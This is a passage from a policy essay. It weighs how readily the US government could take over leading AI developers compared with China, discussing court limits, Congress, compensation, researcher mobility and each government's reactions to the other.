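The most obvious difference is that American courts can block a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress. A president who tried to seize an AI developer would want a law that authorised it, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might be enough. The company would argue that an act for directing industrial production does not let the government run a research laboratory.

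None of the leading Chinese developers is known to have sued over the travel list or the pressure to buy Huawei chips. American developers can sue, but officials can do a lot before a judge rules. Lawsuits are therefore more useful against a permanent takeover than against a sudden restriction like the June order, which shut down two models overnight.

Aschenbrenner's project would need trillions of dollars from Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers in the elections of 3 November. They had at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats in early counts, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. From January 2027, Trump will need votes from Democrats, who are expected to investigate the companies' dealings with his administration.

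Divided government in the United States makes a merger of the leading developers harder to arrange, but tighter control is still possible. Voters are pressing members of Congress to slow AI down, and a frightening enough incident could unite Congress. Because China's national legislature has no comparable role, China's leaders could approve a takeover quickly, but that would show little about what Congress would accept.

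American shareholders could also demand a high price for a nationalised developer. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and investors would argue for years about the value of a company that expected to build superintelligence. A contract with a willing developer would be cheaper, which is one reason to take Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing more seriously than the prospect of outright nationalisation. Chinese officials can put pressure on investors without buying them out, for example by holding up a listing.

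Free movement may be the most important barrier in practice. An American researcher who objects to working under guard can resign, join a competitor or criticise the plan in public. Many researchers at American developers are foreign citizens, so the companies would lose some of their best people under a security clearance rule. In *AI 2027*, the US government sidelines some non-Americans in May 2027, but by then AI systems do so much of OpenBrain's research that losing staff matters less. If researchers remain as important as they are now, the same rule would do much more harm to American AI development.

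China can keep AI researchers in the country but cannot make them do good research. Researchers in the United States could leave, so the Chinese travel list is little evidence of how Washington would keep a team together.

### Two governments that watch each other

Even a dramatic event in China would be a poor independent test of forecasts about the United States, because each government reacts to the other. China penalised American companies in June 2026 after the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of military companies. China's draft export rules use the same computing threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order. American officials restricted Mythos partly because they feared foreign intelligence services. Within weeks, Chinese officials, who also feared Mythos, were discussing limits on China's own best models.

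Researchers who compare societies call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who pointed out that two societies with the same custom are not two separate pieces of evidence if one copied it from the other. Suppose a takeover in one country would double the odds that the general forecast is right. Two unrelated takeovers would double the odds twice, raising a reader's confidence in the forecast from 50% to 80%. If the second government acted only because the first had, the odds would double just once, raising it to 67%.

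Imitation still matters for predicting American policy, whether or not the general forecast is true. If China took over its AI developers, fear alone could lead the US government to do the same. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a large Chinese effort, or the discovery of Chinese spies, would help persuade Americans that they need a government AI project, so his forecast for the United States depends partly on how Americans react to China.

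American arguments for more government control usually start from Chinese competition. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The recommendation came before China's travel approvals and export proposals, so it cannot have been a response to them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that American developers must fix severe security weaknesses to keep a lasting lead over the Chinese Communist Party, with or without a national project. One weakness is that American data centres depend on components made in China.

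The Republican chairmen of the two House committees come closer to citing Chinese control as a reason. They want to ban Chinese models from government systems because they believe the developers answer to Beijing. That argument supports restricting Chinese companies, but not putting American ones under a security agency.

The Trump administration draws a different lesson from the same rivalry. Trump argues that slowing AI with tighter regulation could give Chinese companies an advantage. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejects a pause because other countries would carry on. Officials who think this way could still accept much closer security control, as long as it did not slow the companies down. They would find it easier to support clearances and guarded data centres than a limit on training.

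Some analysts think heavy control would damage what it was meant to protect. Jordan of ChinaTalk believes Xi learned this from his own campaign against internet companies, which would make China's record a warning to Washington. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on policy at OpenAI, objects for a different reason. According to 24/7 Wall St., he fears that classified testing and oversight by the intelligence agencies will lead to the government deciding who gets access to the best models. OpenAI would lose business under such a system, so he has an interest in opposing it. But he gave this warning in June 2026, the same month the Commerce Department decided who could use Mythos.
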